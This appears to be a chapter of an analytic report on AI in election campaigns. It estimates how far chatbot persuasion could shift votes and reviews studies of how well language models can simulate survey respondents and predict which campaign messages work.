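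The effects would also be very hard to measure. Suppose researchers texted a random half of 2,000,000 voters and could learn how everyone voted, which no real experiment can do. With the rates in the example, the texts would raise the candidate's support by 0.04 pp, but the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.14 pp, so the experiment would probably miss the effect.

It would be better to randomize later, among the people who reply. If 20,000 people reply, the model could try to persuade half of them and give the rest neutral information about how to vote. The expected difference would be 2 percentage points, because the comparison would exclude people who ignored the text. If everyone answered a survey afterwards, the margin of error would be 1.4 points, and the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only a quarter answered, the margin would double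 to 2.8 points. A vendor the size of Convos could run such an experiment during an ordinary campaign.

Simon's argument about attention applies less to conversations that voters start themselves, because no campaign has to pay for their attention. OpenAI reports that people use ChatGPT to explore political issues and test arguments, as well as to ask where to vote. Suppose 1,000,000 people ask an assistant about an election and its answers lean slightly towards one side. If the answers are only a twentieth as persuasive as the texting bot, they change 0.25% of votes, or 2,500. If the effect fades at the same rate as the bot's, 1,000 of those changes last, which is two and a half times the gain from the texts.

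This reply is weak because it depends on how many people consult a chatbot about their vote. Bernard thinks it is less obvious that ordinary users work through voting decisions with chatbots than that they use them to look up information. Those who do can also be swayed by the chatbot's factual errors. Matt Lusty, a Utah consultant, told Deseret News that he asked ChatGPT in 2024 which candidate a "MAGA Republican" should vote for, and it recommended one because of a Trump endorsement that did not exist.

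The main effect of these tools may also be something other than changing minds. Recent research has cast doubt on how well campaigns persuade voters, and most of their digital work aims to mobilize people, according to the Brennan Center's *Generative AI Political Advertising*. Alter likewise thinks that texts can still raise turnout and that AI might help. A model that reminds 20,000 supporters to vote, or saves a small campaign the cost of a copywriter, could affect a close race without changing anyone's opinion, and the persuasion experiments didn't measure effects on turnout or campaign costs.

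## How well can a model stand in for survey respondents?

In late 2026, the best language models could estimate public opinion about as accurately as a random sample of 20 to 50 people. This figure comes from *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested sixteen models on more than 1,400 survey questions. Models become much more useful when a pollster gives them some real respondents' answers to work from.

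### Building a silicon sample

To simulate a survey, a researcher writes a prompt that describes a person, for example a 45-year-old married woman in Ohio who left school at 18 and votes Republican. The prompt also includes a survey question and its answer options, and the model picks an answer. The researcher repeats this for hundreds or thousands of profiles, then weights the answers so that each group's share matches its share of the real population. If 80% of simulated Democrats and 30% of simulated Republicans back a measure, support is 55% in a sample with equal numbers of each. Weighted to an electorate that is 60% Republican and 40% Democratic, support is 50%.

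A quicker method is to describe a whole population, such as American adults in October 2026, instead of individual respondents, and ask the model what percentage would choose each option.

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace silicon sampling, the use of language models in place of survey respondents, to *Out of One, Many*, the 2023 article that named it. In that article, Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 backstories based on real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it complete a sentence about whom each person had voted for. GPT-3 put Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1%, against 40.4% in the survey. It put Donald Trump's share at 43.2% in 2016, against 47.7% in the survey, and at 47.2% in 2020, against 41.2%. Only the 2020 election was held after GPT-3's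 training data ended. Most of the backstories included party and ideology, which make an American's vote fairly easy to guess.

Argyle's team argued that a model trained on text by all sorts of people has absorbed many political slants, and that a backstory selects the one that fits. They used the term algorithmic fidelity for how well this works. Madden (2025) explains in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* that algorithmic fidelity concerns the links between attitudes, background and behaviour as well as the totals. If regular churchgoers in a real survey oppose abortion more than similar people who stay at home, simulated churchgoers should too.

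James Bisbee and colleagues ran this test on ChatGPT in 2023 and published much less favourable results in 2024. They simulated 7,530 participants in the same academic survey and asked them to rate their feelings towards groups such as Democrats, immigrants and Muslims from 0 to 100. The averages were fairly close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little, and simulated partisans were more hostile to the other side than real partisans. Of the relationships the team estimated between attitudes and background, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. The results also changed with the wording of the prompt, and the same prompt gave different answers in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

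Simulated answers that vary too little can lead researchers to plan a real survey with too few people. Bisbee's team calculated how many partisans they would need to survey to detect a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012. They got 33 using ChatGPT's answers and almost ten times as many using human answers.

These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. Neither article gave a figure that a campaign could compare with the price of a poll.

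### Measuring a model in people

Bang and colleagues define a model as worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as the results from r people picked at random from the population. The formula is r = V/G, where V measures how much people's answers vary and G measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth.

For one question, V is the true share choosing each option times the share not choosing it, summed over the options. If a question splits the public 60/40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The expected squared error of a random sample of n people, also summed over the options, is V/n. With 100 people, that is 0.0048, or 0.0024 for each of the two options, and the square root of 0.0024 gives a typical error of 4.9 percentage points. With 23 people, the typical error is about 10 points.

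G is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true shares for each option. A model that predicts 50/50 when the truth is 60/40 has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. V for that question is 0.48, so a model that always missed by that much on such questions would be as accurate as a random sample of 0.48/0.02 = 24 people. Bang and colleagues average both V and G over many questions before dividing, because luck could make a model look very accurate or very inaccurate on a single question.

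A pollster can also combine a model's prediction with n real interviews. If the model is worth r interviews, the best weighting counts its prediction as r extra respondents. The combined estimate is then as accurate as one from n + r interviews, provided that the real interviews are independent of the model. For example, if 54% of 100 real respondents support a measure and a model worth 23 interviews predicts 60%, the combined estimate is (100 × 54 + 23 × 60)/123, or 55.1%. On a question that splits 60/40, adding this model reduces the typical error from 4.9 to 4.4 points.

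Using the model saves a little money. At $2.50 per respondent, the price in the Senate simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, 23 respondents cost $57.50. The model is more valuable when recruitment methods are expensive or the population is hard to reach.

### What the models were worth

The models came from six developers and ranged from free ones that run on a home computer to the strongest commercial ones. Each estimated percentages for 961 questions from seven older survey programmes and for 250 questions from new polls in nine countries. Fieldwork for the new polls began between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after the models were trained, so the results could not have been in their training data. The table compares the models with some estimates made without a model.

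| Source of the estimate | Worth on older surveys, in people | Worth on new polls, in people |
|---|---|---|
| The same share for every option | 4 | 5 |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 | 13 |
| Real answer to the same question in another population | 10 | 17 |
| Five open models | 6 to 8 | 7 to 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |

On older surveys, using the real answer from another country or group as the prediction worked better than every open model. Such answers were available for only some of the questions in the new polls. The commercial models did better on the new polls largely because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models perform better.

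Accuracy varied widely around the average. On the median question from the older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 59 people, and on a quarter of those questions it matched a sample of at least 179. But the worst tenth of questions produced half of its total squared error, and a campaign that needs the answer to one question doesn't know whether that question is in the worst tenth.

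Simulating individuals did not help. When Bang and colleagues averaged the answers of sixteen personas instead of asking for the percentages directly, Claude Fable 5.2 went from being worth 23 people to 22, and GPT-6.1 Sol from 20 to 16. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found a larger gap with questions that let people tick several answers. Panels of up to 500 personas missed the real shares by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.3 points for asking directly, which did better in all nine comparisons.

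The panels left out some quite common answers entirely. In the real survey, 22% of Americans reported visiting an emergency room, but two of the five models produced no simulated American who had. "No visit" is the most likely answer for most kinds of people, so a model that picks the most likely answer for each persona gives them all the same one. Asking each persona for the probability of every option mostly solved the problem. The average error fell to 5.3 points after Doudkin adjusted the probabilities to respect the survey's limit on the number of answers.

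A large simulated panel also gives a false impression of precision. With 10,000 respondents, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1 point on a 60/40 question, even if the model's typical error is 10 points. Madden points out that simulated answers are outputs of a model and not draws from a population. Generating more of them gives a more exact estimate of what the model would answer, which may still differ from what people would answer.

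### Why sixteen models are barely better than one

Averaging several models gives a campaign little benefit over using the strongest one, because the models' errors are related. On older surveys, sixteen models combined with the best possible weights were worth 25 people, against 23 for the strongest model alone. On new polls, the combination was worth 50 and the strongest model 49. If the errors were unrelated, the models' individual values would add up, making the combination worth 207 people on the older surveys and 331 on the new polls. Even the actual combined figures are slightly too high, because Bang and colleagues chose the weights using the same questions on which they evaluated the combination.

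Averaging two models' predictions adds little because models tend to be wrong about the same things. If two models are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging their predictions multiplies the worth of one model by 2/(1 + ρ). The worth doubles when the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), rises by only 11% at ρ = 0.8, and stays the same when the errors are identical (ρ = 1). Among GPT and Claude models of similar strength, ρ was between 0.68 and 0.81. Bang and colleagues suspect that the models draw on largely the same public record and lack the same information. They tested the models without web search, and a model that can look up recent polls might do better.

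Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. The two strongest models' estimates were almost three times closer to each other than to the true shares, measured by squared distance. When the best model missed a share by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six models on 60 questions in 12 countries and found that disagreement between them is still a useful warning of error. Given one estimate that was clearly off by more than ten points and another that was clearly within ten, the models disagreed more about the worse one 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But 58% of the variation in errors was common to all six models, and comparing them cannot reveal that part.

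About two thirds of the common error was also the same in every country. If models overstate support for a policy by 8 points in both France and Germany, they still get the difference between the two countries right. Disagreement between models was therefore a better guide to errors in these differences, picking out the worse estimate 87% of the time. (The same cancellation might make a message's effect easier to predict than the level of support.) Even after Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most, 55% of the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict were off by more than ten points, down from 64%.

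### Giving the model some real answers

An error is easier to correct when it is similar across groups. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of all voters and 60% of voters under 30 support a measure, and a poll then finds 42% support among all voters. The model was 8 points too high overall and was probably too high by a similar amount for voters under 30, so 52% is a better estimate for them than 60%.

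If the two errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, this correction multiplies the model's worth by 1/(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.8, it multiplies the worth by 2.5, whereas adding a second model whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's would raise it by 11%. If ρ is below 0.5, the correction lowers the model's worth.

Bang and colleagues tested this with 246 questions from weekly polls by The Economist and YouGov. Instead of doing the subtraction themselves, they put real results from other questions in the same poll into the prompt. For Claude Fable 5.2, a few real results were worth far more than a dozen other models:

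| What the estimate used | Worth in people |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 alone | 31.2 |
| With twelve other models | 32.7 |
| With real results from 3 other questions | 38.5 |
| With real results from 10 other questions | 45.3 |
| With real results from half the poll (about 29 questions) | 50.5 |

The gain was largest when the prompt included a closely related question, such as the favourability of another politician from the same list. On those questions, the worth of Claude Fable 5.2 rose from 23 to 125. On the rest, the four models that gained most improved by 28% to 41%. Other pollsters' results from the same week barely helped, and the same pollster's results from the week before barely helped either. This suggests that the gain did not come simply from information about recent news or the pollster's habits.

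The effect on subgroups was even larger. Campaigns care a lot about groups such as young voters or independents, but a normal poll contains too few of them for a precise estimate. Bang and colleagues looked at twenty demographic and political groups. Using the overall result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as polling 15 members of the group, and using Claude Fable 5.2 without any real data was as accurate as polling 27. Correcting the model's prediction by subtraction, as in the example of young voters, raised this to 116. When the prompt included the overall result, the figure was 163.

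A campaign would still need to know the overall result accurately, and the figure of 163 is an average over very different groups. Real interviews were still the better source on Black and Hispanic respondents. The polls interviewed roughly 170 and 200 of them each week, while the model given the overall result was only as accurate as 103 and 118 interviews. The main subgroup results come from one pollster, but they held up fairly well in other polls, where giving the model the overall result raised its equivalent sample size for party groups from 35 to 128.

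Recent real answers to the same question are better still. For 44 questions that the weekly polls repeated, the previous result, typically 12 days old, was worth 286 people, while the models alone were worth between 18 and 86. With a limited budget, asking fewer people every question also worked better than asking more people half the questions. Interviewing 50 people on every question and adding the model's predictions was worth 81 people per question, while interviewing 100 people on half the questions and using the model to estimate the rest was worth 72.

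### Surveys the model may have memorized

A model can predict survey answers well just because its training data included the published results. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, but only 13 to 79 on the six other older programmes. Bang and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of memorization. The models couldn't have directly recalled the results of the new polls, and they still rank in almost the same order on them, so memorization can't explain why some models are better than others. But it could easily inflate a vendor's scores if the vendor demonstrates its simulated panel on famous surveys.

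Asking a model whether it has memorized survey results doesn't reliably show whether it has. Doudkin found that models did not reproduce published tables when asked, but they could still have adjusted memorized figures. He therefore tested them on unpublished results that he calculated for three narrow demographic groups. Neither personas nor direct questions predicted these results better than repeating the national figures, which were off by 7 points on average.

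Three groups is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the weekly polls, where five of the eleven GPT and Claude models predicted subgroup answers less accurately than simply using the overall result for every subgroup. The strongest models beat that baseline, so at least some of them seem to capture how groups differ.

### Flattened groups and thinly covered regions

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) argues that models misrepresent demographic groups and portray their members as too similar. Its evidence comes from studies of four models, with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. Newer models still have related problems, though they don't all err in the same way.

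In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans and asked how each person had answered two questions about vaccines. Of the respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4 mini predicted that everyone agreed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% disagreed. Models can differ sharply on a particular question like this, even though their errors overlap a lot on average.

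The three models assigned the neutral answer to only 0% to 5% of people. Huang and Lee suggest that the models infer a position from each profile, whereas some real people have no opinion. This would be a serious defect for a campaign looking for undecided voters. All three models were also less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.62 steps on the five-step scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

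Ordinary statistical predictions also lose some variety. Ku and colleagues compared three language models with a random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees) trained on real answers to a Taiwanese election survey. The random forest's predictions varied about 72% as much as the real answers, and the language models' predictions varied 67% to 85% as much.

Models are weakest on populations that appear less often in online text. On American questions in OpinionQA, the weakest model was worth 7 respondents and the best was worth 79. On Afrobarometer, which surveys African countries, the range was only 5 to 17. Part of the gap may be due to models having memorized American polls.

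Larger models will probably not quickly close the gap between simulated and real survey answers. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) found that models reproduced survey answers better when trained with more computation, but that a model's general ability predicted its accuracy well only for some populations. Among 35 models, scores on general benchmarks explained 60% of the differences in accuracy about Canadians, 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. The link was stronger for places whose cities the training text mentioned more often.

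Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 83 times more computation could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. This estimate assumes that a straight-line trend continues until the error nears zero, but the newest models' low scores on Afrobarometer give little reason to expect that.

### Right about individuals, wrong about the total

Predicting each person's answer is a different task from predicting what share of a population would give each answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a measure. A model that predicts support for all 100 is right about 60 individuals but overestimates total support by 40 percentage points. A model that labels a random 60 of them as supporters gets the total right but is right about only 52 individuals on average. A vendor could truthfully advertise either model as the more accurate one, depending on which task it measured.

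Ku and colleagues gave the models each Taiwanese survey respondent's answers to 28 questions, and the overall distribution of answers to the questions the models had to predict. The best model predicted 52% of individual answers correctly, compared with 58% for the random forest. Ku and colleagues describe this as roughly 90% of what a trained method can achieve. But always guessing the most common answer gets 47% right, and the best model improved on that by only about half as much as the random forest did. The best model did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, where the three models averaged 23% and the random forest scored 56%.

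Models can look better on totals than on individual answers. *Simulating Public Opinion* (Miranda and Balbi, 2025) found that a small open model predicted individual Americans' answers about as well as a random forest did, but came closer than the random forest to the overall distribution of answers on most topics.

Improving a prompt for one of these tasks can make it worse for the other. Huang and Lee tried six versions of their prompt, varying where party appeared in the profile and whether the text was a casual description or a formal survey record. They scored individual predictions with a measure that gives no credit for assigning everyone the same answer. This score rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, although only seven gains were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

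The effect on the predicted distribution of answers depended on the model. On the question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, the formal version brought the distribution closer to the real one for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but moved it further away for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though Claude's individual score rose. Claude's distribution was already 0.37 steps off on a three-step scale, and the formal version added only about 0.04 steps. This happened on only one of the two questions, but it recurred with two other formal wordings, so it was probably not due to chance.

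Huang and Lee also reran the original prompts one to two months later. The individual scores hardly changed, but on vaccine safety, GPT-5.4 mini's predicted distribution had moved closer to the real one and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had moved further away. A campaign that checks a prompt against real answers in the spring may need to check it again before the autumn.

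## Can simulated respondents pick the better message?

Simulated respondents can probably help a campaign discard weak drafts, but a simulated test alone is an unreliable way to choose the best one. Across 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. Ranking twenty similar drafts is harder, and the top draft's lead in a simulated test may be mostly error.

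### Errors that cancel

A message test measures the difference between two groups' answers, so a model can misjudge how many people support a policy and still get a message's effect right. Suppose 50% of voters support a policy without reading anything and 54% support it after reading message A. A model that overstates support by 10 percentage points in both groups predicts 60% and 64%, which still gives the correct effect of 4 points.

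The errors in the two conditions cancel more fully the more closely they match. If each has a standard deviation of s and the correlation between them is ρ, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of s × √(2(1−ρ)). When s is 10 percentage points, a correlation of 0.92 leaves an error of 4 points in the effect, and reducing that to 1 point requires a correlation of 0.995. Campaigns often choose between messages that differ by a point or less, so almost all of the error has to cancel for simulated respondents to pick the better one reliably.

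Errors that depend on the message don't cancel when two drafts are compared. A model that overestimates how persuasive statistics are will favour every draft that contains them. The way simulated people answer can also distort the measured difference between drafts. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report (Smith, 2026), found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. If 99% of simulated voters support a measure before reading anything, no message can raise support by more than one percentage point.

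Simulations can just as easily exaggerate a message's effect. Suppose every simulated voter has a 48% chance of supporting a measure, and a message raises that to 52%. If the model gives only each voter's most likely answer, support jumps from 0% to 100%. Asking for the probability of each answer, which improved Doudkin's panels, avoids this jump.

### Seventy experiments

The largest test of whether models can predict effects is a study by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer, which *Nature* published in July 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. According to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley, the researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, the experimental messages and the survey questions, and asked it how those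 people would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a slightly different version of the archive. It reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, where 1 would mean that the two rose exactly in line. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so memorized results can't explain the success. The published article again found strong correlations, both for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended and for predictions by open models. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants.

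Bickley reports that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. If the model doubled every effect, the ranking of messages would not change, but the error would matter when a campaign decided how much to spend, because an ad with a predicted effect of 4 percentage points would deliver only 2.

The team also assembled 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many ways of changing the same outcome. GPT-4's predictions correlated less well with the 606 effects in these studies than with the effects in the main archive, but they did about as well as pooled expert forecasts. The lower correlation is more relevant here because a megastudy is closer to a campaign's message test.

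Other sets of experiments also suggest useful but uneven accuracy. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects. It also cites about 78% accuracy across 276 field experiments in economics. This second result is encouraging because field experiments measure what happens outside a survey, although these tested economic interventions rather than political messages.

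### A high correlation with every choice wrong

The correlation across a whole archive can be nearly perfect even if a model picks the worse message in every experiment. The table shows three invented experiments, each comparing two messages.

| Experiment and message | True effect, pp | Predicted effect, pp |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential ad A | 1 | 2 |
| Presidential ad B | 2 | 1 |
| Policy text A | 5 | 6 |
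| Policy text B | 6 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar factual claim A | 12 | 13 |
| Unfamiliar factual claim B | 13 | 12 |

The correlation over all six rows is 0.98. The predictions correctly rank presidential ads lowest and unfamiliar claims highest, and those gaps are much larger than the gaps within each experiment. But a campaign only chooses between ads for the same candidate, and the model got all three of those comparisons wrong.

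Real effects also vary widely between experiments, from 0.8 percentage points for the average 2020 presidential ad in the Swayable archive to 23 points for the propaganda articles Goldstein's team tested. Someone would predict results across many experiments fairly well knowing only that people rarely change their minds about presidential candidates and readily accept claims that are new to them.

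If a forecaster knew every experiment's average effect but nothing about the differences within each experiment, its correlation across the archive would be the square root of the share of variation that lies between experiments. If that share were 72%, the forecaster would reach 0.85 with no ability to choose between messages in the same experiment. The actual share in the archive may differ. GPT-4 probably has some ability to rank similar treatments, given its results on the megastudies, but the 0.85 correlation doesn't measure how much.

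Human forecasters show the same gap. Their pooled predictions were about as accurate as GPT-4's in the archive of 70 experiments, but Broockman's forecasters did barely better than chance with political messages, partly because the measured effects were noisy. Matching human forecasters is therefore weak evidence that a model can test political messages well.

### Wording, direction and personas

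Drafts of a message often differ by only a phrase, and models can be poor at judging how a phrase affects people. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The rewording made human and model ratings significantly less similar, by an amount that varied across models. The study compared moral ratings, not the effects of messages on people, so it doesn't measure how often a model would choose the wrong draft. But it does show that good results on familiar texts may not carry over to slightly different ones, which matters because a campaign's drafts are new.

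Predicting only the direction of an effect is easier. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat three foreign-policy experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues had published in 2022. One described the options for fighting an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost, and measured how often people took the risky option. Another tested whether deaths in a military incident made people more likely to think the adversary had acted deliberately. The third tested whether people thought less of a proposal when it came from an adversary.

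The human participants had decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where a leader decided after hearing from advisers. The simulation copied these arrangements, with one GPT-4o agent for each group member. The agents wrote messages in rounds and then gave their decisions privately.

For people deciding alone, the simulation matched all three human results, which were two significant effects in the expected direction and one effect that was not significant. In groups, the human and simulated effects pointed the same way in five of six comparisons, and four of the six also matched on statistical significance. Random guessing would get at least five of six directions right 11% of the time, and the six comparisons come from only three experiments. The epidemic problem is also well known in psychology, and Kertzer's results were public two years before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model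 may have learned the answers in training.

Even reliable predictions of which way a message will move opinion would not help a campaign much in choosing an ad. Most messages written to persuade move opinion at least a little in the intended direction, and the campaign needs to know which one moves it the most.

How the prompt describes the respondent can also change the result. When Zhu and colleagues ran the experiments on GPT-4o without personas, the proposal's source significantly affected its answers. The source had no significant effect on the answers of the human participants or the simulated personas. In the other two experiments, adding personas also brought the spread of answers closer to that of the human participants. A campaign could reach different conclusions about the same message depending on whether its prompt included a persona.

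Campaigns also want to know which voters a message works on, but the evidence that simulated respondents can show this is weaker. Zhu and colleagues tested 108 combinations of treatment and personal trait to see whether the trait changed the treatment's effect. The human and simulated results agreed in 91 of them, all cases where neither showed a significant pattern. The human data showed six significant patterns and the simulation eleven, with none in common. Chance alone would produce about five in 108 tests, so the human data may have contained few real patterns for the simulation to reproduce.

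In the 154 psychology experiments, GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Smith also reports exaggerated group differences. Together, these findings suggest that a simulated test could easily lead a campaign to think it needs separate messages for groups that respond to the same one.

### The best of 20 drafts

Even a tester with no systematic bias will, on average, overestimate the effect of the draft that scores highest. Suppose a campaign has 20 drafts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 pp, and a simulated test scores each draft with random error that has a standard deviation of 4 pp. The assumed 2 pp spread is between the 1.4 pp among the 2018 ads in the Swayable archive and the 3.4 pp among the 720 messages in the model-size experiment.

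The scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 pp. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 8.4 pp above the average draft. But true effects account for only 2²/(2² + 4²), or one fifth, of the variation in scores, so on average about 1.7 pp of the winner's lead is real and the other 6.7 pp is luck.

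Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. It also occurs in ad tests on real people, but it is larger here, mainly because the simulated scores are noisier.

A gain of 1.7 pp is still worth having. A perfect tester would gain 3.7 pp, and a survey would need about 156 real people per draft to match the simulated test's accuracy on a yes/no question, which would cost roughly $7,800 for 20 drafts at $2.50 a respondent. But a campaign that believes the score and expects an extra 8.4 pp may put its whole budget behind the ad, or skip the human test that would have found a better one.

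Generating more drafts makes the exaggeration worse:

| Number of drafts | Winner's score above average, pp | Real advantage, pp |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 2.9 |

Going from 20 to 1,000 drafts adds 6.1 pp to the winner's score but only 1.2 pp to its real advantage.

It's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the lead is real. The true effects of the 2020 presidential ads had a standard deviation of only 0.3 pp. If the same tester scored 20 such ads, the highest-scoring ad would be 7.5 pp above average, nearly as far as before, but its true advantage would be 0.04 pp.

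The remedy is to shrink the scores towards the average, in this example by multiplying each lead by one fifth. Halving the leads to correct for the doubling in Ashokkumar's study would shrink them far too little. The right factor depends on how widely the true effects vary and how large the model's errors are, and a campaign can learn both only by testing some of its messages on people.

### Screening before a human test

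Such a noisy tester is most promising as a way to choose which drafts to test on people. Suppose the campaign with 20 drafts can afford 5,000 respondents, for $12,500. It could spread them over all the drafts, or test only five drafts chosen by the model, with 1,000 respondents each. The table gives the expected real advantage of the winning draft, again assuming a spread of 2 pp and a model error of 4 pp.

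| Method | Human respondents | Real advantage, pp |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 1.7 |
| 250 people for each of 20 drafts | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| The same, with the model's scores averaged in | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| Model picks 5 drafts, 1,000 people for each | 5,000 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 people for each of 20 drafts | 20,000 | 2.9 |

Screening with the model gives most of the benefit of the $50,000 test for a quarter of the price. It works because the model only has to keep a good draft somewhere in its top five, and the larger human samples are used for the harder task of comparing those five.

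The risk is also small. If the model's scores were noise, the campaign would be testing five random drafts and would gain 1.8 pp, only slightly less than if it spread its respondents over all 20. A model that consistently gave high scores to the wrong kind of message would do more damage, because it would remove the best drafts before the human test. Including one or two randomly chosen drafts in that test along with the model's top-scoring ones would help to reveal this bias.

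The winning finalist's score in the human test would still overstate its effect by about 1.2 percentage points. A campaign can ignore this if it only needs to choose an ad, but if it needs to know how well the ad works, it should test the winner again on new people.

### Adding predictions to human answers

Researchers can also use a model's predictions to make the result of a human experiment more precise. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) call silicon sampling unreliable as a replacement for people. They study what they call mixed-subjects trials, in which the researcher has predicted answers for every participant but real answers from only some.

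The basic formula takes the average effect the model predicts for everyone and adds a correction, which is the human effect minus the predicted effect among the people who answered. Suppose a model predicts an average effect of 6 percentage points across 10,000 voter profiles, and the campaign interviews a random 1,000 of these voters. Among those interviewed, the predicted effect is 7 points and the human effect is 4. The combined estimate is 6 + (4 − 7), or 3 points.

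The model overestimated the effect by 3 pp among the 1,000 people interviewed, so the correction subtracts 3 pp from its prediction for all voters. The corrected estimate is lower than the 4 pp measured in the interviews because the model predicts a larger effect for the interviewees than for voters in general, which suggests that the sample happened to include people who are easier to persuade.

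If the campaign chooses whom to interview at random, the model's predictions for the interviewed group and for everyone will be the same on average. The predictions then cancel, so the expected result is the true effect however biased the model is, which is a major advantage over using simulated answers alone.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Poor predictions add noise through the correction, so researchers usually give the model less weight. In the example, the full method lowers the human estimate by 1 pp, while a weight of 0.25 lowers it by 0.25 pp, to 3.75 pp. With a very large number of predictions and the best possible weight, the variance of the estimate falls by the fraction r², where r is the correlation between predicted and real individual answers within each condition. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces variance as much as recruiting a third more respondents would,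 and a correlation of 0.3 as much as recruiting a tenth more. A campaign can often get much of this gain without a model by adjusting for respondents' party and earlier opinions.

In practice the benefit can be close to zero. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on the individual foreign-policy experiments, using a quarter of the human data and treating the full human result as the truth. The average error was 0.086 with the human answers alone and 0.085 with the predictions added at a weight estimated from the data, typically 0.11 or 0.12. At full weight, the error rose to 0.100.

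They also tested whether predictions could correct a human sample with too many people of one kind, a common problem with online panels. Across 120,000 simulated samples, the adjustment moved the estimate in the right direction 54% of the time but reduced the error only 41% of the time, because it often overshot. On average, the uncorrected human samples were more accurate. The experiments were few and used GPT-4o, an old model, so a newer model's predictions might deserve more weight. Van Loon and Kanopka provide software for dividing a budget between interviews and predictions, so a campaign can spend less on a model that adds little.

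Bickley notes that in the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with people's forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. A campaign could average its staff's guesses with a model's scores, at almost no cost, before deciding which drafts to test.

### Which decisions a simulation can support

*Fake Plastic Voters*, a preprint by Claudio Novelli's team, sets out rules for political parties on simulated focus groups. Novelli told Karpas that the rules begin with the purpose of the group. A party that wants to understand how people feel about an issue or make sense of politics should talk to real people, because a simulation misses silences, embarrassment and the meaning people work out together. A simulation may be acceptable for testing a message or a position, depending on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones.

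Risk here largely means how hard the decision would be to reverse. Using simulated answers to choose which five drafts to test on people carries little risk, because a bad choice will show up in the human test, but using them to choose the slogan for a national campaign is much riskier.

Novelli ranks simulated respondents by how closely they resemble real people. A chatbot that invents a persona ranks lowest, and a "digital twin", a copy of a particular person built from that person's data, ranks highest. Twins are costly to run and raise legal problems, so he prefers a simulated population that reproduces the statistical make-up of the real one. Even then, he warns, models simulate average behaviour better than they simulate outliers, the unusual people who can shift opinion around them.

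It is less clear whether more detailed simulations are more accurate. Personas improved some results in the foreign-policy experiments, did not improve Bang's estimates of opinion and made Doudkin's worse. A party would do better to judge a simulation by how well it predicts the results of the party's past message tests, especially the differences between messages within each test.

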